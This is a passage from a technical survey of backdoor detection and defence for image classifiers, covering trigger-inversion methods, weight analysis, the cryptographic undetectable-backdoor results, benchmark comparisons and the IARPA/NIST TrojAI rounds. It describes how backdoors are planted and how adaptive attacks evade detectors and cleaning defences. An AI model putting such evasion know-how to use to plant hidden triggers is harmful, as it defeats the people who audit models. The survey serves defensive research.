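*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation by treating the searches as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. K-Arm first gives every search two short rounds. After that, it picks a search at random about 30% of the time and otherwise continues the most promising one, judged by whether its mask is already small or is shrinking quickly. The random choices matter because early mask sizes can be misleading. In one of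 the paper's examples, the true target's mask was larger than many of the others until the fifth round.

K-Arm also saves time by discarding unlikely target classes before it inverts triggers. A network trained to label stamped images of cats and trucks as aeroplanes also learns to associate some cat and truck features with aeroplanes, so its aeroplane score tends to be slightly raised even on clean images. K-Arm keeps only the classes with scores raised in this way. For universal triggers on ImageNet, this cut the candidates from 1,000 to about 20.

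To avoid false alarms, K-Arm also searches for a patch in each direction between two classes and compares the patch sizes. If a small patch turns class A into class B merely because the two look alike, a small patch can probably also turn B into A, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction.

Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds and classified about 90% correctly. In rounds two to four, K-Arm took three to six minutes per model, compared with more than eight hours for Neural Cleanse. It was also more accurate than an exhaustive search. They explain that a method that searches every clean class at length eventually finds small natural patterns that behave like triggers, which cause false alarms.

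None of this relaxes the assumption about size. K-Arm even replaces the outlier test with a fixed limit, which for TrojAI models is a mask size of 300. Shen and colleagues place photo filters and other large triggers outside the scope of their method, and they left the filter models out of this comparison because some rival methods did not support them. (Their leaderboard entries did face filters, and ranked first or second in all four rounds.)

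*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) later tested K-Arm on 20 models for each of three trigger types. K-Arm detected all 20 BadNets models, none of the models with filter triggers, and two of those with input-specific triggers. Shen and colleagues had reported perfect detection of input-specific triggers, with four backdoored models on each of two datasets. They had relied on raised scores on clean images, with an adjusted threshold, rather than on the size of the recovered trigger. Both results may therefore be right, and the raised scores may be a better clue than the mask when the trigger varies from image to image.

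### FeatureRE: looking for a fixed pattern inside the network

FeatureRE, proposed by Wang, Mei and colleagues, looks for the trigger's effect in the network's internal features. It splits the model at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into feature values, and the second part, B, turns those values into a label.

A colour filter changes every pixel, and by a different amount in each photograph, but its effect on the features can be much simpler. Suppose the network has 100 features, and the filter always sets feature 7 to a high value and feature 31 to zero. If those two values are enough to produce the target label, the other 98 make no difference. Geometrically, all the triggered images lie on a flat surface in feature space, called a hyperplane:

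H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

Here a is an image's list of features, m selects a few features instead of a few pixels, and t gives their values. Wang, Mei and colleagues examined models with six kinds of backdoor and found that most triggered images lay close to such a surface, while clean images did not.

FeatureRE searches for the feature mask together with a small neural network, F, that alters images. F can learn a filter or a warp, which no single patch could imitate. The search limits how much F can change an image, requires the selected features to take nearly the same values for all the altered images, and restricts the mask to about 5% of the features. If the resulting trigger sends more than 80% of images to the target class, the method flags the model.

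FeatureRE's reported average accuracy was 93%, 23 percentage points above K-Arm's. On CIFAR-10, it found all 20 BadNets models, 18 of 20 each for filters and warps, and 19 of 20 with input-specific patterns. It needed ten clean images per class. The samples are small, so one more mistake among 40 models would lower the accuracy by 2.5 points. But the gap on filters is too large to be an accident.

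FeatureRE keeps the assumptions of "small" and "fixed" but applies them to features instead of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested what happens if the attacker knows this and trains the model so that the trigger's features mix with the ordinary ones. FeatureRE's accuracy on BadNets models fell from 98% to 65%. The attacker's results also got worse, with clean accuracy dropping from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 94%. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 might reject the model for its lower clean accuracy alone.

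### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is small

A trigger can cover every pixel and still be compact in another representation of the image. The sinusoidal stripes of Barni and colleagues are the clearest example. They all have the same frequency, so they change almost none of the terms when the image is written as a sum of waves.

UNICORN, as Reese and colleagues describe it, searches for the right description along with the trigger. It learns a transformation φ from pixels to some other representation, replaces a few elements there, and transforms the result back:

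x̂ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. If φ converts the image into frequencies, a small mask can describe a set of stripes. The method also requires the trigger to act on a separable group of the network's internal activations, much as FeatureRE does.

The triggers that UNICORN recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. This shows that the search can find working triggers of many kinds, but the figure is not a detection rate, because a search can also find working triggers for clean models. *Pick your Poison* shows a trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned.

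Greater freedom to change the image makes this problem worse. A transformation that replaces every photograph with one of an aeroplane makes any good classifier output "aeroplane", whether or not it has a backdoor. Every inversion method therefore needs a rule for which changes count as suspicious. Patches suit inversion well because a rule based on a few pixels is easy to state and clean models seldom satisfy it. A looser rule covers more triggers but makes backdoors harder to distinguish from normal behaviour.

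### Detectors that do not search for a trigger

MM-BD, which Hang Wang, Zhen Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes no assumption about how the trigger changes an image. For each class, it searches for any input, even meaningless noise, that maximises the gap between the model's scores for that class and the runner-up. Training on poisoned images tends to make this gap unusually large for the target class, whatever the trigger looks like, so MM-BD flags a class whose gap is an outlier. It needs no clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested it on four datasets with three types of trigger and reported advantages over several leading detectors. Because it relies on the target class being an outlier, it should have trouble with a model in which most classes are targets.

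Weight analysis doesn't even run inputs through the model. Reese and colleagues describe a version that examines only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. To compute a class's score, the network multiplies the image's features by the weights in that row and adds up the results. In most common networks, these features are never negative. The target class must score highest both on its own images and on triggered images from every other class, so its row tends to accumulate large positive weights.

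The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. If five classes have row sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 4.9, the gap is 2.3 and the range is 2.8, which gives a ratio of 0.82, so the last class looks suspicious. A white square and a sepia filter can both produce this pattern, because both make the model assign triggered images from all the other classes to one class. The calculation does not use the trigger's size in pixels. A source-specific trigger may leave a weaker trace, though, since the model then has to assign triggered images from only one other class to the target.

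Other versions of weight analysis compute many statistics for each model and train a classifier on a collection of clean and backdoored models. These methods don't specify a trigger shape, but the classifier may learn one from the collection. If all the backdoored examples have patches, nobody knows in advance whether it has learned to detect backdoors in general or only those with patches. Reese and colleagues report a test in which the detector was trained on models with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested on models with the other. It reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. This result is encouraging, but the test used only two triggers and small networks trained on pictures of clothing.

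Weight analysis can also miss a backdoor in a large network with an easy task, because many of the weights are barely needed and the backdoor can be hard to pick out among them. It produces only a probability that the network has a backdoor, whereas successful inversion can give the defender a trigger to test.

### The limits that TrojAI reports

TrojAI's teams used trigger inversion with some success over 17 rounds. The main limit listed in TrojAI's final report is that inversion assumes a trigger that is consistent and "small (in the feature space)". Because this assumption is about feature space, a trigger's size in pixels is a poor guide to whether a modern inversion method will miss it. A colour filter that changes every pixel could meet the assumption if its effect on the features is simple, while a small polygon might not if its effect depends on where it appears and what surrounds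 it.

Reese and colleagues also list the computing time and careful tuning that the search needs, models with several triggers for the same class, and triggers that resemble ordinary features of the data.

Gradient-based searches have a further weakness that has little to do with a trigger's appearance. They work partly because a slightly wrong patch usually still has some effect on a backdoored model, which guides the optimiser towards the right patch. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker can train a model to respond much more selectively, and that gradient-based detectors then fail even though the backdoor still works. Another team met the same problem in object-detection models, where the attacker may train the model to ignore all patches except the exact one. The patches the team recovered from such models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, which made them hard to distinguish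 from patterns that fool clean models.

In theory, trigger inversion works best on a patch that is small compared with what the clean classes need, is effective on all or most classes, and still triggers the model when copied only roughly. The standard BadNets attack meets all three conditions. A patch that fails one of them may be harder to find than a filter.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

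The methods discussed so far fail against some triggers because of how they search, so a better search might succeed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical method can detect some backdoors, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The security of much everyday encryption depends on the same kind of assumption.

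One result is that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a defender who can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Roughly speaking, the attacker builds a model that behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so a defender without the key would have to forge one to see any difference. This works for any machine-learning model, but it does not cover a defender who examines the model's internals.

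The other result does cover that defender, who may see the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower family of methods called learning over random features, in which some of the network's weights are drawn at random. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones, or therefore the backdoored model from a clean one.

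The theorem applies to models built in a specific way with a secret key. On those models, an efficient detector cannot reach a ROC-AUC noticeably better than 0.5. Benchmark scores on other models cannot contradict this. To challenge the result, someone would have to test a detector on models built that way and beat guessing, which would amount to breaking the cryptographic assumption. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt high benchmark scores, since it does not imply that BadNets models, or ordinary image classifiers trained on poisoned data, are hard to detect.

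Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the attacker's method affects whether a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, as in BadNets. The model learned the rule through ordinary training on a finite set of labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the attacker's model, and the backdoor does not work.

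The argument applies to any trigger, patch or blend, that an attacker installs this way. It does not apply to the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls the model or its random numbers directly. Kaneko also tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

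Kaneko's theorem is of limited use to a detector such as Neural Cleanse because it assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggered inputs, labelled as such, perhaps from an earlier attack. A defender checking a downloaded model normally has only clean images and must find the first trigger without examples.

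## Controlled experiments: what happens when the trigger is changed

Researchers can test whether patch triggers make defences look more effective than they are by running the same defences against different triggers on the same data and models. In such tests, BadNets, a patch attack, is often easier to stop than other attacks. But the gap varies widely with the dataset and the defence, and the attacks usually differ in more than their triggers.

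### Five attacks on three datasets

Alongside their literature study, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the successful ones took over 170 days of computing time. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). On each dataset they trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They left every defence at its default settings.

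Their attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of small changes that pushes many images towards one class. Narcissus, published in 2023, is a clean-label attack. Some of these attacks failed even without a defence. The table gives the range of average ASRs across the four networks.

| Attack | Labels of poisoned images | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
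|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Changed | About 100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| Blended | Changed | About 100% | 37–99% | 85–91% |
| WaNet | Changed | 54–100% | 34–48% | 48–68% |
| AdvDoor | Changed | 3–6% | 96–100% | Under 0.1% |
| Narcissus | Left correct | Under 0.2% | 47–84% | 0.2–2% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus failed on MNIST and ImageNet-1K, so conclusions about triggers on those datasets depend on the other three attacks. On CIFAR-100, WaNet worked less than half the time without a defence, so a defence that reduces its success rate to 1% has achieved less than one that does the same to BadNets.

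The main results for each trigger are below, averaged over the other settings. NAD retrains a finished model on clean images. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. Trap and Replace draws the attacker's backdoor into a part of the network that the defender can replace. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data.

| Dataset | Attack | Defence | ASR with the defence | Clean accuracy |
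|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BadNets, Blended, WaNet | NAD, PDB | About 10–18% | 92–99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Localised or additive triggers | NAD, PDB | 1% or less | 60–70% |
| CIFAR-100 | Narcissus | Trap and Replace | About 22% | About 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Narcissus | AIBD, Metasift | Low | Single digits |
| ImageNet-1K | BadNets, Blended, WaNet | Metasift | 0.7% or less | About 71% |

The choice among the three working triggers made little difference on MNIST but a large one on CIFAR-100, where Narcissus still worked against most of the defences that left the model usable. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, but the attack still succeeded on about a fifth of the triggered images and clean accuracy fell by at least 19 points. AIBD and Metasift stopped Narcissus only by ruining the model. Even with no poison in the CIFAR-100 training data, average clean accuracy was 3.6% with AIBD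 and 12.6% with Metasift.

On CIFAR-100, the best defences stopped the simple attacks but not the clean-label attack, Narcissus. Other figures from the same experiments suggest that AdvDoor, a dirty-label attack, also got through. Narcissus poisons only the target class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100's training set, so the results at 5% poison must come from the other four attacks. Their average ASR at that rate was 20.5% under NAD and 22.0% under PDB. If BadNets, Blended and WaNet were each at 1% and all four attacks counted equally, AdvDoor's ASR would be about 79% under NAD and 85% under PDB. Correct labels are probably not the only thing that makes an attack hard to remove.

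Simple attacks can also be hard to defend against. Compatibility clustering, which looks for groups of training images that do not fit with the rest, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defence needs testing on both simple and advanced attacks, because one that works against advanced attacks may still fail against simple ones.

They also tried three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different networks but missed successful Narcissus ones. AdvDoor is not a patch attack, so this result does not support the claim that detectors find patch triggers and miss all others.

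Chance also affects these results. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment ten times with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the attack success rate varied widely under more than half the defences. A modest difference between two triggers that were each tested once could easily be noise.

### BadNets and Blended in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues found that most defences removed BadNets, while Blended survived most of them. This result comes from one network, PreAct-ResNet18, with 5% poison. Both attacks change the labels and add a fixed pattern, and neither needs special training, so comparing them gives better evidence about triggers than comparing BadNets with Narcissus.

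The comparison uses the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which depends partly on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. A defence that completely removes a backdoor with an ASR of 98%, without reducing clean accuracy, scores 0.99. If the backdoor's ASR was only 50%, the same complete removal scores 0.75. A weak attack can therefore look resistant, so a comparison of triggers by DER also needs each attack's ASR without a defence.

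A defence's settings can also work better against one trigger than another. Wu and colleagues found that NAD reduced Blended's ASR only when its main setting was high, but setting it too high badly damaged clean accuracy. A defender who tuned NAD only on attacks that milder settings can stop would have no reason to discover this.

A small patch may be harder to detect in one respect. Networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, because connecting a trigger with a label is easier than learning what a cat looks like. A defence called ABL uses this difference to set aside suspicious images early in training. But BadNets images were an exception in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the network learned them more slowly than clean ones. They suggest that the random alterations applied to images in ordinary training often disrupt the patch because it is so small.

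ABL also shows how much the amount of poison can matter when the trigger stays the same. Against the label-consistent patch attack, ABL set aside 500 CIFAR-10 images as suspicious. All 500 were clean when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all 500 were poisoned when it was 10%. A benchmark that used only one of these rates would show either complete failure or complete success at finding the poison.

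### An earlier side-by-side test

The worry that defences suit particular backdoors is almost as old as the defences. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, built nine backdoored models and compared existing defences on them. (Garg had also co-written the BadNets paper.) They described three common pitfalls:

- Researchers test too few attack settings, such as the learning rate used to train the backdoored model.
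- Defences make restrictive assumptions about the trigger or its effect, for instance that it is small or that it always leads to the same class.
- Researchers do not try adaptive attacks that break the defence's stated assumptions.

The table shows seven of the nine backdoors. The figures for Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse are the ASR left after the defence. STRIP checks each input as it arrives, so its column gives the share of triggered images it missed when set to reject 3% of clean ones. An asterisk marks results for which Veldanda and Garg gave Neural Cleanse the target class.

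| Trigger | Images | ASR with no defence | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 99.8% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Photo filter | Traffic signs | 90.1% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 99.95% |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.98% | 96.0% | 38.1%* | 10.3% |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.5% | 90.5% | 28.4%* | 18.4% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8%* | 22.2% |
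| Fixed noise, clean-label | Digits | 100% | 14.7% | 4.8%* | 43.5% |
| Pattern that turns each digit into the next | Digits | 95.9% | 57.4% | Failed | 99.2% |

Veldanda and Garg counted a defence as successful if it brought the ASR below 20%, a threshold they considered generous, and no defence succeeded against every backdoor. Fine-Pruning succeeded only against the clean-label noise trigger. Neural Cleanse succeeded against the noise, the Post-it and a face model with several triggers for one target, but it was given a hint about the target class in all of these cases except the Post-it.

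The two traffic-sign models are the most useful pair for judging patches. Neural Cleanse did better against the Post-it than against the photo filter, as expected from its search for small masks. Fine-Pruning did better against the filter, although 45.5% is still a failure, and left the Post-it backdoor almost untouched. STRIP missed nearly all the triggered images in both cases. So even in 2020, a small patch with a single target class was easy for one defence to handle and very hard for the others.

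The triangle-and-square backdoor uses simple shapes, but it works only when both are present. Neural Cleanse had no effect on it, even when given the target class. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a detector that looks for a single neuron responsible for the backdoor, also failed, because a model can combine the two shapes using several neurons. Veldanda and Garg could run ABS only on this backdoor, since the released ABS program worked only with CIFAR-10 and one type of network. By contrast, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse both achieved their lowest ASR in the table against the clean-label noise. Narcissus's success on CIFAR-100 therefore does not mean that clean-label attacks are harder to defend against in general.

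A defence can fail even when the trigger stays the same. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that respond little to clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. The original paper showed that this worked on a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger. Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with different settings, and the neurons it used then responded to clean images too, so Fine-Pruning could not remove the backdoor without also removing neurons that the model needed for its normal work.

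The follow-up paper *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sorted defences by their assumptions. It found that Neural Cleanse and a similar method assumed a certain trigger size and shape, but that the assumption of a single target class was more widespread. STRIP, for example, allows a trigger of any shape but assumes that every triggered image will be put in the same class. The digit pattern in the table tests that assumption, which replacing a benchmark's patches with colour filters would not do. STRIP missed 99.2% of the images that carried the digit pattern.

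Veldanda and colleagues also proposed a defence that makes few assumptions about the trigger. It first retrains the model on images with random noise, which reduced the ASR to between roughly 0% and 43%. After deployment, it collects inputs on which the original and retrained models disagree, learns from them what the trigger looks like, and retrains the model again, which reduced the ASR to between 0% and 3%. However, the defender can learn the trigger only after the attacker has used the backdoor.

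### When the trigger is not the only difference

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting poisoned examples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. When a defence fails, the useful question is which assumption the attack broke. Comparing attacks can answer that question only if they differ in a single respect.

BadNets and Narcissus differ in at least four ways. Their patterns look different, and Narcissus leaves the labels correct. On CIFAR-100, Narcissus can poison at most 1% of the training set, compared with up to 20% for BadNets in Abad and colleagues' tests. Narcissus was also the weaker attack before any defence, at 47–84% against 97–99%. The gap after a defence reflects all of these differences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger's shape.

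Experiments on one group of defences come much closer to separating these effects. When a network trains on poisoned data, the poisoned images and the genuine images of the target class usually form two separate clusters in its internal features. Several defences use this property, called latent separability, to filter the training set. They look for a class with two clusters and discard the one that seems to be poison. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested four such defences on CIFAR-10 with one type of network. The ordinary attacks in the next table each used 150 poisoned images. The adapted attacks used 150 with the target label, plus some triggered images with correct labels.

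| Attack | Trigger | What differs from BadNets | Spectral Signature | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | – | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | Patch | Labels left correct | 94% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| TaCT | Patch | Works only on chosen source classes | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | Faint picture | Trigger | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
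| Adapted patch | Patches | Labelling and use of the trigger | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted blend | Faint picture | Trigger, labelling and use of the trigger | 13% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The percentages are the shares of poisoned images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs. (Figures close to a third or two thirds may mean that a defence found all the poison in some runs and none in others.)

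BadNets and Blend differ mainly in their triggers. Activation Clustering and SCAn found practically all the patched images and none of the blended ones, so a researcher who tested either defence only on BadNets would have badly overestimated it. The comparison is imperfect because Blend was also a slightly weaker attack, with an ASR of 89% against 99.9% for BadNets. The kind of trigger hardly mattered for SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences, which caught at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack.

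Qi and colleagues defeated SPECTRE by changing how the attacker labels images and places triggers in the poisoned data, without interfering in the training. None of the four defences removed more than 10% of the poison from the adapted patch attack. When the network was retrained on the data each defence had cleaned, the patches still worked 93% to 98% of the time. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model without poison.

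Qi and colleagues also measured how far apart the clusters were, using a silhouette score where lower numbers mean weaker separation. BadNets scored 0.47 and ordinary Blend 0.26, so changing the trigger from a patch to a blended picture roughly halved the separation. The adapted patch scored 0.09 and the adapted blend 0.11, so the patch was no easier to separate than the blended picture once the attacker had adapted.

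This is strong evidence that a patch can be hard to find, but the adapted attack does not isolate the effect of the labels, since it also changes how the triggers appear in training. Qi and colleagues tested the two changes separately for the blended version. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison when only the use of the trigger changed, 28% when only the labelling changed and 7% when both changed. The labelling change alone also reduced the attack's ASR with no defence from 89% to 52%. The adapted attacks became noticeably easier to detect when the attacker used as many as 1,000 poisoned images with the target label.

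Xu and colleagues attacked one traffic-sign dataset with BadNets and with a rotation trigger, using the same type of network, the same target class and a 5% poisoning rate. The repair method NAD reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.21% but left that of the rotation attack at 99.99%. MCR, another repair method, reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.14% but that of the rotation attack to only 62%.

NAD may have failed because it relies on fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to imitate where the copy's activity is concentrated. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* notes that if fine-tuning has not removed the backdoor from the copy, it is unclear what the original can gain by imitating it. For rotation, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely lowered the ASR even after 30 passes through the data. However, the extra rotations in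 their training data, which also made their Neural Cleanse result harder to interpret, may partly explain why the backdoor persisted, because BadNets had no equivalent treatment.

Wu and colleagues varied only the trigger in some experiments, mainly to measure how well the attack worked. They trained models with a patch in one position and tested it in others. On CIFAR-10, a patch learned in the top left corner also worked in the top right but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. They also varied the opacity of the blended picture and the strength of SIG's stripes, and both strongly affected the ASR. A comparison between patch and blended triggers can therefore change with the settings used for each.

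To isolate the trigger's effect, an experiment would have to keep the labels, the number of poisoned images and the training the same, and adjust the triggers until they worked equally well without a defence. It would also need several runs. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, for example, repeats each defence test with ten random selections of clean images and runs 122,236 experiments in total.

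### Trigger, dataset and network

Changing the dataset or the network can affect a defence as much as changing the trigger. The following figures from Abad and colleagues are averages over several attacks.

| What changed | Defence | Result in one setting | Result in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Trap and Replace | ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 | About 51% on ViT-B/16 |
| Poison rate | Metasift | ASR of 8% with 0.5% poison | 68% with 20% poison |
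| Dataset | NAD | Clean accuracy of 62–68% on CIFAR-100 | 0.1% on ImageNet-1K |
| Dataset | Metasift | Clean accuracy of 9–13% on CIFAR-100 | About 71% on ImageNet-1K |

Changing the dataset even reversed the order of the defences. NAD was among the best on CIFAR-100 but useless on ImageNet-1K. Metasift ruined models on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, where the ASR with Metasift varied by less than one percentage point across the BadNets, Blended and WaNet triggers. PDB, the other leader on the smaller datasets, failed completely on ImageNet-1K.

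Some of this effect may come from the defences' settings rather than the data. Abad and colleagues kept the default settings, which each defence's inventors may have chosen using small datasets, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences perform worse than they could have. Larger datasets also change the attacks. BadNets had an ASR of about 80% on ImageNet-1K, compared with nearly 100% on MNIST.

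Very low clean accuracy can make the ASR meaningless. With no poison in the training data, models repaired by NAD on ImageNet-1K had an average "ASR" of 50% and a clean accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A model that gives the same answer for every image has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the target class and zero otherwise. The average would be 50% if half the models had collapsed onto the target class, so it doesn't measure the effect of any trigger.

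Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of the dataset effect. Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a set of German traffic signs. Defences also became worse at restoring the correct label as the number of classes grew from 10 to 43, 100 and 200. This makes sense, because when there are more classes, a model that stops giving the attacker's label can still output more wrong labels.

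The choice of network can change which trigger looks strongest, even before any defence is tested. In Wu and colleagues' tests, BadNets worked especially well on VGG19-BN, while attacks whose effect varies from image to image, such as WaNet, generally worked less well there than on the other two networks. They suspect this is because VGG lacks residual connections, which let signals skip layers and may strengthen a backdoor's signal as it passes through the network. A study that used only VGG could therefore rank the same triggers differently from one that used only ResNet.

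## The TrojAI image rounds: triggers set, scores reached, triggers missed

In most of the experiments above, the same people trained the backdoored models and tested the defence. In TrojAI, one group built thousands of models, and competing teams had to work out which of them had backdoors. From the second round onwards, the image models included whole-image filters as well as patches, so the same detectors can be compared on both. Patches were harder to detect than filters in the last image-classification round.

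### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented TrojAI to potential contractors in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as lead contractors. University groups worked with them, and NIST ran the tests with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and two other research centres. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI system and to the removal of backdoors.

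TrojAI assumes that a customer receives a finished model and cannot see how it was trained. For each round, the evaluators trained a large number of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split them into three sets. They published the training models with the correct answers so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the test models hidden and used them for the official scores. They also held back the holdout models to check whether teams had adjusted their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions.

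Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on a virtual machine with no internet access. According to Reese and colleagues, sending out the test models would have let teams supervise their programs more closely, but it would also have let them examine suspicious models by hand, and IARPA wanted detectors that work automatically.

The evaluators produced 19,264 models for these datasets over the whole programme. About a third of them, 6,479, belong to the five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers. The rest include language models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware classifiers. Outside researchers also use the models. For example, *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tests a new detector on TrojAI, which it calls a "challenging benchmark", and measures the detector's accuracy and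 the time it needs per model.

### The five image-classification rounds

The models in all five rounds classify invented traffic signs. The evaluators pasted these signs onto photographs of real roads. They planted the backdoors by changing labels, as in BadNets.

| Round | Trigger types | What the triggers attacked | Added difficulty | Training, test and holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Polygons | All classes | None (5 classes and 3 network designs) | 1,000, 100 and 100 |
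| August 2020 | Polygons and five filters | One, two or all classes | Filters, 5 to 25 classes, more than 20 network designs | 1,104, 144 and 144 |
| December 2020 | Polygons and filters | One, two or all classes | Adversarial training | 1,008, 288 and 288 |
| February 2021 | Polygons and filters | Chosen source classes | Up to two triggers in a model | 1,007, 288 and 288 |
| September 2022 | Polygons and filters, with some filters in one region only | Chosen source classes | Up to four triggers in a model, up to about 130 classes, more conditions and decoys | 288, 216 and 216 |

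Only one TrojAI round tested patches alone, and it supplied 1,200 of the 6,479 models. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the documentation for the second round, lists three factors that the evaluators deliberately varied: the number of classes, the number of classes attacked, and the trigger type. Trigger type has two levels, polygon and filter, so a balanced design would give each about half of the backdoored models.

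The polygons had 3 to 12 sides and a random colour, and the evaluators pasted them onto the sign itself. NIST gives their size as 2% to 25% of the image area, which is roughly 1,000 to 12,500 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. Even the smallest polygon covers more than twice the share of the image that a 3-by-3 square covers in CIFAR-10, and the largest exceed the 19% at which Neural Cleanse stopped working on German traffic signs. The filters varied far less, because the evaluators chose them from a fixed list of five: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster.

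*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), which tests a detector on the first three rounds, describes August and December as harder than June. Besides the filters, its reasons include the larger number of classes and the triggers that work on only one or two classes. The June models also used only three network designs, according to *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, NIST's official record for that round's data. A lower score in August could therefore have had several causes.

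In December, NIST added adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by training it on images with small hostile changes. This should reduce false alarms from natural patterns that act like triggers. Reese and colleagues report that such patterns were common in the August models, which had no adversarial training. So the December round may have been easier in this respect, although it was more elaborate.

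### Conditional triggers

A BadNets patch usually works on any image. Many of TrojAI's patches worked only if the image or the patch met certain conditions:

- "Class-conditional" is TrojAI's term for a source-specific trigger.
- A spatial trigger works only in the right part of the sign, such as the bottom left.
- A spectral trigger works only in the right colour.
- A texture condition requires the right surface pattern on the trigger.

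According to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, the documentation for the last of the five rounds, the spatial condition applies only to polygons. The spectral condition also applies to filters, so one filter activates the backdoor and the others do not.

With these conditions, a single shape can have several effects. For example, a red triangle at the bottom left of sign 2 might make the model answer "sign 3", while the same triangle at the top right makes it answer "sign 4". A blue triangle might have no effect in either place, so someone who found the triangle but tried it only in blue would conclude that it was harmless.

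The evaluators trained models on all these conditions the same way they did for source-specific ones, by including correctly labelled counterexamples such as a triangle in the wrong place. NIST calls these counterexamples spurious triggers and used many more of them in September 2022. It added some to the training images of clean models, which therefore learned to ignore the polygons, so a detector could not succeed just by checking whether a model had been trained on images with polygons.

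All these polygons are still patches, but they lack some properties that make a BadNets patch easy to find by trigger inversion. For class-conditional triggers, a model with 130 classes has 130 × 129 = 16,770 pairs of source and target classes to search. In September 2022, NIST allowed 15 minutes of computing time per model, or about a twentieth of a second per pair, so detectors needed a way to rule out most pairs before they began a proper search.

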